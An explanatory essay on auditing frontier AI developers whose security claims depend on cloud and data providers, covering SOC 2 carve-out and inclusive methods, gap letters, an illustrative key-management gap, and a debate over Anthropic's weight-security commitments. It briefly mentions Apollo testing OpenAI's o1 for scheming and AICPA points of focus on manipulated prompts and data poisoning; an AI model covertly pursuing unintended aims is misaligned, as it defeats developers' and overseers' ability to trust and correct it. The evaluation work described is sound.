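# Auditing frontier AI models when cloud and data providers run part of the controls

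## Audit opinions and the outside firms behind a frontier model

An audit opinion is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether a stated claim meets stated criteria. The best-known opinions concern company accounts, but accountants also give them on greenhouse gas figures, compliance with a law and the security of computer systems. Auditing has only recently extended to AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as a third party's rigorous verification of what developers of the most capable models claim about safety and security, and an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are based on deep access to information that the companies do not publish. Six companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs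 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

The developer, the company that trains the model and makes the claims being audited, often does not own everything those claims depend on. It rents processors by the thousand, buys or licenses data, and sells access to the model partly through other companies' platforms. For example, a claim that no outsider could have copied the model during the past year depends in part on a cloud company's door locks, staff vetting and network software. The cloud company did not hire the auditor and may have no duty to give the auditor access. Accountants have dealt with the same problem in other industries for decades, and most of the terms for it come from accounting.

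### The parts of an opinion

The general rules are in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard and explanatory framework from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). An examination, the accountants' engagement that ends in an opinion, involves at least three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for the matter under audit, and the report's users. Usually, the responsible party makes a claim about that matter and the practitioner looks for evidence that the claim is materially wrong. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions.

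A claim needs criteria, the benchmarks against which someone can measure it. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and by "reliable" it means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent measurements. "Our model is safe" has no such benchmark behind it, and an auditor could not accept it as it stands. "Only staff on the approved list opened the file of model weights between January and June" does have one. (Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

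As a rule of thumb, the IAASB treats evidence from outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and what the auditor observes directly as more reliable than what someone tells the auditor. Both preferences are hard to satisfy when what the auditor needs to observe is in another firm's building. An auditor who cannot get the evidence a claim requires has a scope limitation. If the missing evidence could matter to readers, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, and in some cases considers withdrawing from the engagement.

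Conclusions also differ in strength. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then writes in the positive form that "in our opinion" the company has complied. This is less than certainty, since auditors test selectively and most of what they find is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Once an engagement has begun, an auditor whom a cloud company has refused access cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance for that reason, because the IAASB does not accept a lack of evidence as grounds for the change. Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels, but the reports that cloud companies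 now give their customers follow the accountants' scheme and provide reasonable assurance.

The most common of these in the technology industry is the SOC 2 report, an American report on a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A control is a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or detect problems, such as a badge reader or a second signature. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), customers had often asked for reports on controls unrelated to financial statements, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created the SOC 2 report to meet that demand. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's description of its system is accurate and whether the controls in it are suitably designed, as of a given date. A Type 2 report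 adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and their results.

A Type 1 report could establish that a control is well designed, such as a rule that managers must cancel a technician's badge on the day the technician leaves. Only a Type 2 report would show whether managers actually cancelled the badges. Its conclusion applies only up to the end of the period it covers, and the IAASB states that the practitioner offers no view on whether a process will keep working. This limit matters more for AI than for payroll. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it.

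ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024), a report on a British hosting company, contains all these parts. The claim is a signed assertion by ANS's management that its controls were suitably designed and operated effectively from 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2024. The criteria are the AICPA's published criteria for security. The evidence is more than a hundred pages of tests and their results. The auditor's conclusion, dated 4 November 2024, is favourable but conditional. ANS uses Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the auditor did not evaluate Microsoft's controls. The auditor concluded that ANS's controls achieved their purpose if the controls ANS assumes at Microsoft and among its own customers also operated effectively.

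### Who relies on whom

*Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), a national edition of the international standard ISAE 3402, defines the accountants' terms for these parties. A service organization provides services to other firms, which rely on its controls. A user entity is a customer that relies on those controls. A subservice organization is a service organization that another service organization uses to perform part of its services. For instance, a payroll processor is a service organization, the employer whose wages it calculates is a user entity, and a data centre that hosts the payroll software may be a subservice organization. The standard defines these terms for controls relevant to financial reporting, but SOC 2 reports assign the same roles for security or privacy.

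Archibald and Ditto (2023) write in *Subservice Organization Management* that all subservice organizations are vendors, but not all vendors are subservice organizations. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, a supplier remains an ordinary vendor as long as the service organization does not rely on the supplier's controls to meet its own objectives or criteria. A firm that sells desks to an AI developer is therefore an ordinary vendor, while a firm that guards the hall where the developer's weights are stored is a subservice organization if the developer has promised its customers that the weights are secure.

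Whether a supplier is a subservice organization therefore depends on the claim being audited as well as on the supplier, so no single list of a developer's subservice organizations will work for every audit. A company that labels training examples and has no access to the weights is an ordinary vendor when the claim is about theft of the weights, but its controls may be indispensable when the claim is about what the model learned from.

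The report must treat a subservice organization in one of two ways. Under the carve-out method, the description names the subservice organization and the services it performs but omits its controls. The auditor does not test those controls but does examine how the service organization monitors the subservice organization. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the subservice organization's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them with the rest. The subservice organization's management must also sign its own assertion, as the audit firm Schneider Downs explains. In a SOC 2 examination, the service organization's management chooses the method. In the AICPA's separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme, however, management is responsible for every control in the programme, whoever performs it, and must describe them all, according to *Comparison of SOC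 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

The condition in the ANS opinion concerns two kinds of controls. Complementary subservice organization controls are those that a service organization assumes its carved-out provider operates. According to Schneider Downs, the service organization can meet the criteria only with these controls in combination with its own. Complementary user entity controls are those it assumes its customers operate, such as choosing strong passwords and reporting staff departures.

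### The chain behind one model

The providers behind a frontier model do quite different things for the developer. Following one model from its data to its customers helps show these differences.

The first firms in the chain supply data. Some license text, images or recordings to the developer. Others employ annotators, who write sample answers, rank the model's replies or label harmful material for use in training. These suppliers decide where the material comes from and keep records of its origin and terms of use. They may also screen out personal or illegal content before delivery. An annotation firm recruits and vets its workers, checks that they follow the instructions, and should notice if they paste in answers from another company's chatbot. The developer can inspect the files it receives, but the files alone are poor evidence of how the supplier obtained them.

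Training then takes place on a cluster of thousands of specialised processors wired together, which the developer often rents from a cloud provider. The provider's most obvious controls concern the building. Schneider Downs gives physical and environmental security over servers as an example of what a carved-out cloud service such as Amazon Web Services, Azure or Google Cloud would provide. The provider also separates tenants' network traffic, installs the firmware (the low-level software built into the machines), limits which of its own technicians have administrative access, and destroys failed drives. It meters usage for billing, so it also holds a record of how much computing the developer used.

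When a developer keeps a trained model's weights in a cloud storage service, it shares the work of protecting them with the provider. The developer decides which of its people and programs may read the weights. The provider enforces that decision, encrypts the disks, makes backup copies, deletes them on instruction and logs each access. It often also runs the hardware that holds the encryption keys. An auditor who examined only the developer's list of permissions would not know whether the provider enforced them.

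Copies of the weights then go to data centers in many places, because running the trained model, called inference, takes enough processors close enough to customers to meet demand. OpenAI lists Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle among the firms that supply cloud infrastructure for its API and its business versions of ChatGPT, in countries that include Norway, Japan and Brazil. Someone could steal the weights from any site that holds a copy. Customers' questions also pass through these machines, so the host's controls affect privacy as well as the risk of theft, and its spare capacity affects whether the service stays available.

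At the last link, a cloud platform sells the model to its own customers. The platform may open their accounts, identify them and store the logs, and in some arrangements it also runs the content filters and watches for abuse. The developer may see little or nothing of what those customers ask. If the developer claims that it detects and bans people who misuse its model, that claim is true of these customers only to the extent that the platform's controls work. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models as Azure OpenAI. The service has its own SOC 2 report, which Salesforce's customers can reach through Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for Azure OpenAI.

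A single cloud company can fill several of these roles for one developer. It can rent out the computers used for training, provide storage, host the model and sell access to it. Each role involves different controls, and a report on one of the company's services does not necessarily cover the others.

### A customer and a supplier at once

A developer is a customer of its cloud provider, or in accountants' terms a user entity, and has to operate whatever complementary user entity controls the cloud provider assumes. It is also a service organization, because other firms rely on the service it sells. OpenAI tells business customers on its *Trust Portal* that its products are covered by a SOC 2 Type 2 report and that an independent auditor has evaluated its controls. Salesforce shares OpenAI's report with its own customers under confidentiality terms, on a separate page from the Azure OpenAI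 one. OpenAI is thus a supplier to Salesforce, and OpenAI's cloud providers supply Salesforce indirectly.

The standard-setters foresaw such stacking, and a footnote in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3402 states that an auditor who reports on a service organization is in the position of a customer's auditor with respect to that organization's own suppliers. The developer's auditor therefore writes one report, reads others, and has to reconcile them. The cloud provider's and the developer's reports each list what that company assumes the other does. If each company assumes the other reviews the access logs, both reports can be accurate while nobody reviews the logs.

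According to the Journal of Accountancy article, a company's management remains responsible for the tasks it outsources and for how the supplier performs them. A developer that rents cloud computing therefore cannot excuse a false claim about its model by blaming the cloud provider, even though it may know no more than its auditor about what the provider did.

### Controls and properties of the model

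Some of the claims that people want audited are about controls, for example that two employees must approve any export of the weights. Others are about model properties, meaning what the model can do, how it behaves, and which data shaped it. Claims of this second kind, which payroll processors mostly do not face, are true or false whatever procedures surround the model.

The IAASB's rules let accountants report on physical characteristics, such as the capacity of a facility, and on systems and processes, such as a company's internal control. It lists the two separately, and each needs its own criteria and evidence. An auditor can conclude that a reservoir's inspection routine works well without measuring how much water the reservoir holds. Similarly, a Type 2 report that finds no exceptions at a data centre doesn't show whether the model trained there can write malicious software.

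Evidence on model properties has mostly come from organisations other than those that audit controls. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI names the American and British government AI institutes and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo. METR tested OpenAI's o1 model on autonomy and AI research tasks, and Apollo tested it for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. None of this work required an audit opinion on physical security. Brundage and colleagues caution against relying on model tests alone. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, so even a rigorous test of the model can give a misleading picture of the overall risk.

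Test results and evidence about controls bear on each other, but an auditor would have to establish each connection. Testers examine one copy of a model at one time. Showing that customers receive the same model also requires evidence about the controls over which version goes onto which servers, and on a resale platform the provider may run some of those controls. Brundage and colleagues give the amount of computing used in training as an example of a claim an auditor might verify. That figure is likely to come from logs, and the IAASB regards internally generated records as more reliable when the controls over them are effective. Test results can also be evidence about controls. If a model recites long passages from a collection that a data supplier was supposed to have filtered out, that is evidence against the filter, though the passages may have come from another source. Much of the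 disagreement about providers is over which of these inferences an auditor may draw, and from whose records.

There are four ways to deal with controls that an outside provider runs. The auditor can leave them out of the examination and say so, as ANS's auditor did with Azure. The auditor can instead test them along with the developer's controls. Engineers can check the provider's machines, for instance through hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the firmware and software it is running. Or lawmakers and contracting parties can require the provider itself to keep records, give access or report.

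## Leaving the provider's controls out and saying so

ANS's auditor carved out Azure, as most auditors do with a cloud provider. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes the carve-out method as standard and the inclusive method as rare and logistically complex. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for customers of a compliance software company, also calls the inclusive method uncommon. AI companies follow the same practice. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software to legal departments, carved out its host, Azure, and the AI search company Exa relies on subservice organizations for computing, storage and processing.

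### The case for a carve-out

An auditor's access comes from the client. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3402, the client agrees to provide all the relevant information it is aware of, including service level agreements, and to give the auditor unrestricted access to its own staff. It cannot promise access to another company's staff, so the standard treats the inclusive method as generally feasible only if the client and provider are related or their contract provides for it. If a client planned an inclusive report but could not arrange access to the provider, the auditor may accept a switch to the carve-out method. Auditors are supposed to be more suspicious of a client who asks to drop a control objective because a bad result looks likely.

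The second argument is that the provider already has an auditor. Digital Realty, which runs data centres for other companies, had accountants examine its data centre services for the whole of 2023. If every tenant sent its own auditors instead, the provider would have to escort each team through rooms it promises to keep closed, and the teams would repeat the same tests. A single examination costs less and brings fewer outsiders into the building. The firm that performs it also gets to know the site better than a developer's auditor could on a first visit.

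Finally, defenders of the carve-out method argue that leaving out the provider's controls misleads nobody if the report discloses it. An auditor who follows ISAE 3402 must state that the examination did not extend to those controls. The auditor must also state that the report is only for customers and their auditors, who understand enough to weigh it along with other information. The claim under audit excludes the same controls, so the lack of evidence from the provider is not a scope limitation. The auditor must refuse an engagement so narrow that its report is unlikely to be useful to those readers, which limits what a client can carve out. Defenders therefore consider a carve-out more honest than an opinion that covers the cloud company based on a day's visit.

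Two of these arguments are weaker for a frontier model than for a payroll processor. The provider's auditor examines a description written for the common needs of many customers, and ISAE 3402 allows that description to omit details that one customer considers important. A frontier developer is an unusual customer because it guards a file that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. The readers of an opinion on a frontier model may also include officials and members of the public who have never seen a SOC 2 report and might not notice that the opinion excludes the provider's controls. The argument about access holds for any developer whose contract with the cloud company has no terms on audits.

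### From SAS 70 to SSAE 18

The method is older than cloud computing. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), on clients that had handed payroll or similar work to another firm, called a service organization. Its guidance for the client's auditor did not specifically mention subservice organizations, the firms that a service organization itself uses, but a later interpretation addressed them. A version of that interpretation survives in *AI 18* (auditing interpretation 18) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB tells these auditors to read the guidance on a company and its service organization as covering the subservice organization too.

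In 2011 a new American standard, SSAE 16, replaced SAS 70 for accountants who report on service organizations. It kept the carve-out, which Safari Books Online's *AT 801 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization* defines much as it is defined today. SOC 2 reports, then new, came under a separate section, AT 101. The next standard, SSAE 18, applied to reports dated on or after 1 May 2017, according to the journal Compact. KLR's *Moving from SSAE 16 to SSAE 18* (2017) says it introduced complementary subservice organization controls. Accounting Today's *Recodifying SOC reports* notes that companies already had to name the services they bought and say whether they had carved out the provider. Under SSAE 18 they also had to describe the controls they were counting on the provider to operate.

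According to O'Reilly's *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2020*, AT-C 320 covers only controls likely to be relevant to customers' financial reporting. KLR, an accounting firm, is therefore too broad in describing SSAE 18 as bringing all these reports under that section. A SOC 2 examination follows AT-C 205, the general section on examinations, and the rules on describing providers come from the AICPA's description criteria (DC section 200). ISAE 3402 has the same financial scope as AT-C 320, though it offers some guidance for engagements on other kinds of controls. An auditor who reports on the security of model weights would therefore apply the general standards and borrow from AT-C 320 and ISAE 3402.

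The international standard, ISAE 3402, defines complementary user entity controls but, unlike the American standard, has no matching term for controls that the client assumes are in place at a subservice organization. It requires the auditor to state that the work did not extend to the provider. Readers of an American report also learn what kinds of controls the client assumed the provider had in place.

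### The procedure

Suppose a developer kept its model weights in rented cloud storage and claims that, from January to June, only people on an approved list could read them. An auditor and the developer's management would leave the cloud company's controls out of the audit in five steps.

Management first identifies the provider. According to Compass IT Compliance, AT-C 320 requires the description to name the provider. Identifying providers is easy for a company with one cloud host and harder for a developer that moves copies of its weights among several. The auditor can compare management's list with invoices and records of where the weights went. Omitting a host from the list is worse than carving it out, because readers don't know to ask about it.

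Management then describes the service, and the auditor must evaluate whether the description is adequate. Compass IT Compliance adds that the description should let customers and their auditors understand what the report covers and what it does not. ContractPodAI describes Azure's role as cloud hosting, which may be enough for a company that runs all its software there. A frontier developer would have to be more specific, because it might rent a training cluster from one company and storage and key management from another. Readers need to know which company does what to look for the right evidence about each.

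The third step is to list the controls the developer assumes the provider operates. Under the description criteria, management lists the types of controls and the trust services criteria they help to meet. The auditor of Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own finance company, notes that the description does not disclose the actual controls at the subservice organizations. So a reader may learn that the developer expects the cloud company to restrict physical access, but not whether that means a guard, a fingerprint reader or both. The developer writes this list alone, and under the carve-out method the provider does not have to agree to it or even see it.

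The auditor then tests the controls the developer uses to monitor the provider, which Schneider Downs says a carve-out description must include. For SOC 2, criterion CC9.2 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) similarly requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its vendors and business partners. The accompanying guidance mentions setting requirements for vendors, assessing their performance and dealing with any problems.

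A developer's review of the provider's own audit report can count as monitoring. In a typical test, the auditor would ask for the developer's written review of the cloud company's latest SOC 2 report and check who did the review, when, and what they did about any failures the report described. The review is evidence that the developer's staff read the report with some care, but only indirect evidence that the cloud company's controls worked, and no evidence for months the report did not cover. For stronger monitoring, the developer could continuously collect the cloud company's access records, or try to reach its own stored weights from an account that should have no access. Its auditor could then test those procedures.

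Last comes the wording of the opinion. Its logic is easier to see with letters. Let D stand for the developer's controls operating effectively, P for the assumed controls at the provider, U for the assumed controls at the developer's customers, and G for the promised result, which here is that no unapproved person could read the weights. The auditor has tested D. The auditor has also judged that D, P and U together would give reasonable assurance of G. The opinion therefore supports two statements:

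- D is true.
- If D, P and U are all true, there is reasonable assurance of G.

A reader who wants to conclude G still needs evidence for P and U. If a technician at the cloud company steals the weights because the company never checked its technicians' access, P was false, but the developer's auditor made no mistake.

### Reading the provider's report

A reader looks for P first in the provider's own SOC 2 report. Compass IT Compliance says that having to obtain this report is a burden the carve-out puts on customers. The developer's auditor also needs the report, both to judge the developer's monitoring and because the developer, as the provider's customer, has duties under it.

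The auditor first checks the scope of the cloud company's report, which covers only the services and locations it lists. A report on ordinary storage in Virginia is little evidence about a cluster of AI processors in Norway. The auditor compares the list, by name and location, with each service the developer's claim depends on. In the example, that would include storage, the key service, the computers that loaded the model and the network between them. If a service is missing from the list, the claim needs other evidence or must be narrowed to exclude that service.

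Type 2 reports cover periods of very different lengths. QuesTek's (2026) covers twelve months, from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026, while Windsor Group AG's (2026) covers about three, from 20 February to 20 May 2026, and Exa's covers three, from 19 June to 18 September 2025. If a developer makes a claim about a whole year and its provider has a three-month report, no tests of the provider's controls cover about three quarters of that year. A clean report from the year before does not make up for the missing months, because under ISAE 3402 satisfactory evidence from earlier periods does not justify less testing in the current one.

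Even a twelve-month report rarely covers the same period as the developer's. If the cloud company's reporting year ends on 30 September and the developer's on 31 December, the developer's auditor has nothing from the cloud company's auditor for October to December. Reports also take time to appear. ANS's auditor, for example, signed about three months after the period ended.

Companies usually cover such gaps with a gap letter, also called a bridge letter. *Volume II · SOC 2* (2026), an online guide, describes a customer who asks in January about a report that ended on 30 September. The provider's management writes that nothing material has changed since then. No auditor vouches for the letter, and under ISAE 3402 the auditor has no duty to perform further procedures after the report is dated. For many purposes, it is reasonable to accept a letter covering three uneventful months at an established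 cloud company, but the letter is poor evidence if the company opened a new data hall and moved the developer's weights into it during that time.

Next the auditor reads the exceptions, the cases where tests found that a control had failed. A report with a favourable opinion can still contain exceptions, because ISAE 3402 requires the provider's auditor to report every deviation found, along with the sample size, even after concluding that the control achieved its objective. The standard requires this because a failure too small to change the opinion may still matter to a particular customer. For example, a cloud company's auditor might sample forty departed technicians and find one who kept administrative access for an extra week. Most customers could ignore that, but an AI developer would want to know whether the access extended to the machines that held its weights.

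Management's explanation of an exception deserves less weight than the test result. ANS (2025) puts its responses to testing exceptions in a final section, which contains other information from the company. Auditors read such sections for inconsistencies with the rest of the report but do not normally test what management writes there.

The next item is the provider's list of complementary user entity controls. The provider's auditor has not checked whether any customer operates these controls, but the developer's auditor can check whether the developer does, because the developer is its client. If the cloud company assumes that customers approve every change to an access policy, the auditor can take all the changes between January and June and look for the approvals. This test can remove one of the conditions in the cloud company's report.

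The last item is the provider's own carve-outs. A cloud company may rent data halls from a landlord such as Digital Realty and carve the landlord out of its report, just as the developer carves out the cloud company. Let Q be the claim that the landlord's controls work. The cloud company's report then supports P only if Q is true, and a reader who wants G must also find the landlord's report, which has its own scope, dates, exceptions and assumptions. The PCAOB's interpretation has auditors of public companies consider the relationship among all three parties, but it does not give them the evidence.

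The reader may not be entitled to the evidence either. Under ISAE 3402, a report is intended only for the customers of the company that commissioned it and for those customers' auditors. A hospital that uses the developer's model is a customer of the developer, but probably not of the cloud company, and is even less likely to be a customer of the landlord. It may have to rely on the developer's word that someone between the hospital and the landlord has read the landlord's report. Each additional company in the chain makes it more likely that an assumption in one report has no counterpart in the next.

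### The keys to the model weights

Such a mismatch can occur even with only two companies. Encryption keys are a good example because both companies handle them.

Cloud storage services commonly encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second, which stays inside tamper-resistant hardware at the cloud company. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted file key to the cloud company's key service. The key service checks the developer's access policy, decrypts the file key, returns it and writes a log entry. The server can then decrypt the weights and hold them in memory, where they must be unencrypted for the model to run.

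The table compares two simplified lists, made up for illustration. The cloud company's list contains the duties it assigns to customers, and the developer's list contains the duties the developer assumes the cloud company performs.

| Task | Cloud company's list of customer duties | Developer's list of assumed cloud duties |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which people and programs may use the key | Yes | No |
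| Review the log of requests to use the key | Yes | No |
| Remove the access of the developer's departing staff | Yes | No |
| Guard the building and the key hardware | No | Yes |
| Give administrative access only to approved cloud staff | No | Yes |
| Destroy failed drives | No | Yes |
| Review what approved cloud administrators do with their access | No | No |

The first six tasks each have an owner, but the seventh, supervising the cloud company's administrators, is on neither list. The cloud company had a good reason to leave it out, since it would not ask its customers to do this. The developer assumed that the cloud company would choose its administrators carefully and did not consider what they did afterwards.

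Suppose an approved administrator, while repairing a server, copies the decrypted weights from its memory. The developer's staff review the key log and find only the server's normal request. The guards, the approvals and the drive destruction have all worked as described. Every control on both companies' lists could have operated all year, and an auditor for each company could have given a favourable opinion.

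The developer's auditor shares the blame for this with the carve-out, because the auditor should have objected to the design of the controls. The auditor concluded that the developer's controls were suitably designed, assuming that P and U held. ISAE 3402 requires an auditor reaching that conclusion to identify the risks that threaten the objective and link controls to them. An approved cloud administrator is plainly a risk to the claim that nobody outside the developer's list could read the weights. None of D, P or U includes a control against that risk, so together they do not give reasonable assurance of G.

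The omission is easy to miss because the usual review starts from the lists. The developer's staff match each of the cloud company's customer duties to something the developer does, which would reveal a duty that nobody at the developer performs but not a task missing from both lists. To find a missing task, somebody has to start from the claim and work through every way an outsider could come to read the weights, asking at each point who would stop it or notice it. Vague wording makes this harder. If the cloud company is "managing encryption keys" in the developer's list and customers are "responsible for key management" in the cloud company's list, key management seems well covered, but no one may be doing it.

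Once the auditor has found the gap, the developer can close it in several ways. If the cloud company already reviews its administrators' actions and has an auditor test that review, the developer can add the control to its assumptions and cite the cloud company's report as evidence. If the report doesn't cover such a control, the developer can negotiate for a rule that cloud staff need its approval before each access to its machines, and for a record of what they did. Keeping the second key in the developer's own hardware stops the cloud company from decrypting stored files on its own, but the running server still holds readable weights. If none of this is available, the developer can narrow the claim to its own staff and programs. That claim would be accurate, but it would leave out one of the groups best placed to steal the model.

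### The AICPA's proposals of 2026

The AICPA is revising both sets of criteria behind SOC 2 reports. In October 2026 it proposed new trust services criteria, the benchmarks for judging controls. The draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

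This is a larger change than the last revision. In 2022 the AICPA left the criteria unchanged and updated only the guidance and the points of focus (EY, 2022). Points of focus are considerations listed under each criterion to help companies and auditors apply it. Auditors also use the existing criteria for other examinations, such as those of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the new criteria to be specific to SOC 2 and its shorter companion, SOC 3.

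Umesh reports that the October draft adds points of focus on how a company governs AI, monitors its models and manages training data. Others cover manipulated prompts, telling people when AI produced an output, the risks of automated decisions, and data poisoning, which means tampering with training material so that the model learns something harmful. The points on training data and data poisoning could lead an auditor to ask more about a developer's data suppliers. The rest mostly concern what a company does with its own systems. KPMG also says auditors need to consider when AI is relevant to an examination, partly because of AI in vendor ecosystems.

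These additions may require less than they appear to. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point of focus, as long as they materially meet the criterion. A developer could therefore meet a criterion on risk with few controls against data poisoning, if it and its auditor agreed that its other controls were enough. No point of focus gives the developer's auditor a right to enter a cloud company's building.

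The second proposal bears more directly on providers. In November the AICPA asked for comments on an update to its description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria determine what a company must disclose about a carved-out provider and about the controls it assumes the provider and its own customers have in place. Requiring companies to describe those assumptions task by task, for instance, would make a gap like the one over cloud administrators much easier to see. For now the 2018 criteria remain in use, with guidance from 2022, and QuesTek's and Windsor Group AG's 2026 reports both rely on them.

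The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is separately revising the standards for the auditor's own work. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes drafts issued in February and March, with comments due by 30 June. The new standards would take effect on or after 15 June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026). In *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the compliance vendor Bright Defense expects auditors to pay more attention to the quality and reliability of evidence but cautions that the final requirements may differ.

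The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors is a year before the new trust services criteria could become mandatory. If those auditors use SOC 2 for the first round, they will probably use the existing criteria, unless a developer adopts the new ones early.

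## Bringing the provider's controls into the audit

When a developer says publicly that its model weights are secure, the claim covers every machine that holds a copy, including the many that belong to cloud companies. An auditor who leaves out those machines has checked only part of the claim, which is the basic reason to audit the provider too.

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applies this argument to a real developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) bars the company from training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of these safeguards, ASL-3, which is partly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. The policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3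 should withstand. Habryka points out that Anthropic's models run in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. With an executive's backing, an espionage team at one of those companies could get access to the machines and copy the weights from memory. Habryka concludes that a developer's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security".

Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in cloud environments as they do everywhere else. A second Anthropic employee replied that the policy already excluded this threat, because it exempts "sophisticated insiders" and people at a cloud company with authorised access count as insiders. Habryka answered that almost no reader would take the word that way, and that doing so would enlarge the group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. The employee doubted those numbers, since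 few people at the cloud companies have authorised access to the weights. Neither thought a theft likely. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

For an auditor, the disagreement over "insider" matters more than the 6%. The policy refers at one point to access to the systems that process the weights, while the employee meant access to the weights themselves. A cloud technician who repairs servers may have access to the systems but not to the weights. Criteria this loose would fail the IAASB's test of reliability, because two auditors could count very different groups of people as insiders. Nobody has to list the insiders under a carve-out, but an auditor who had to examine the cloud company's controls would need a definition before starting, and then a list of the people who met it.

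However, an audit based on a developer's claims can check only what the developer has claimed. A later version of Anthropic's policy, for example, puts its security plans in a roadmap of public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. An auditor could report whether Anthropic had reached a goal, but missing it would not make the company's statement false. Developers may also word their claims more cautiously if they expect auditors to check them against the cloud provider's controls.

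### What the inclusive method asks of a provider

The inclusive method is accountants' established way of including the provider's controls in an audit. The auditor tests the cloud company's controls too, so the opinion no longer depends on assuming that they worked. The opinion is still subject to the condition about the developer's own customers.

Both companies must first agree to the audit. According to Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022), the auditor then needs a description of the provider's system, a written assertion from the provider's management, and the provider's cooperation in testing. The assertion appears in the report. In a separate letter of representations to the auditor, management typically confirms that it has disclosed the incidents it knows about and has withheld no relevant records. The AICPA's *Illustrative Management Representation Letter* (2022)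 notes that AT-C 205, the general standard on examinations, requires the auditor to request this letter from the responsible party. An inclusive report needs a second letter from the provider, and Linford & Co adds that every section of the report must change to include the provider.

The testing justifies the cost of the inclusive method. It could reveal that nobody supervises the cloud administrators who repair servers, the gap that the carve-out left open. An auditor could sample the repairs made to the developer's servers between January and June and ask for each repair's approval, the record of commands, and the name of whoever reviewed that record. If nobody had reviewed any of them, the auditor would learn this from the missing paperwork, without having to notice a gap between two lists. An auditor can fail to think of administrators in either kind of audit, but is more likely to think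 of them when tracing real repairs through the cloud company's records.

The auditor also has to be independent of both companies. For instance, an audit firm that helped the cloud company design its access controls could not then examine them for the developer. This shrinks an already small pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the audited company. If the same rule covered the cloud company, a lead auditor would also have to give up any direct stake in the company hosting the model, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

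According to Schellman, the method is rare mostly because providers do not want the trouble and expense of a customer's audit and probably already have a SOC report. Companies that choose the method usually depend on a smaller provider that has no such report. Any exceptions the auditor finds at the provider appear in the company's own report, so the company must be ready to explain them to its customers.

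A large cloud company is the least likely candidate by that description. But Schneider Downs gives another reason to use the method, and it fits a frontier developer well: the provider's services may be so extensive that a report without them is less useful to readers. A frontier developer may also have more bargaining power than most customers because it rents thousands of processors, though it might use that power to negotiate price or delivery dates rather than audit access.

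For cloud companies, the risk to other customers' confidentiality is a better objection to an audit than inconvenience. An auditor sent by one tenant could see another tenant's equipment in a shared building, or learn from the maintenance records how many processors a competitor has installed. This risk is smaller at a training cluster that fills a hall for a single developer than at a site that runs the finished model alongside thousands of other customers' software. At a shared site, the cloud company could remove other tenants from its records before handing them over, but the developer's auditor would then be sampling from a list the cloud company had edited, and couldn't tell whether a missing repair concerned another tenant or the developer's own weights. An auditor who already works for the cloud company could draw the sample from the full list, which leaves the question of how far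 the developer's auditor may rely on that person.

### An examination in which management answers for everything

In the AICPA's examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme, management is also responsible for third parties' controls and cannot use a carve-out to exclude them. If a developer commissioned such an examination of the security of its weights, the cloud company's badge readers and administrator reviews would be part of the developer's programme. The developer would have to describe them and assert that the programme's controls were effective in achieving its security objectives.

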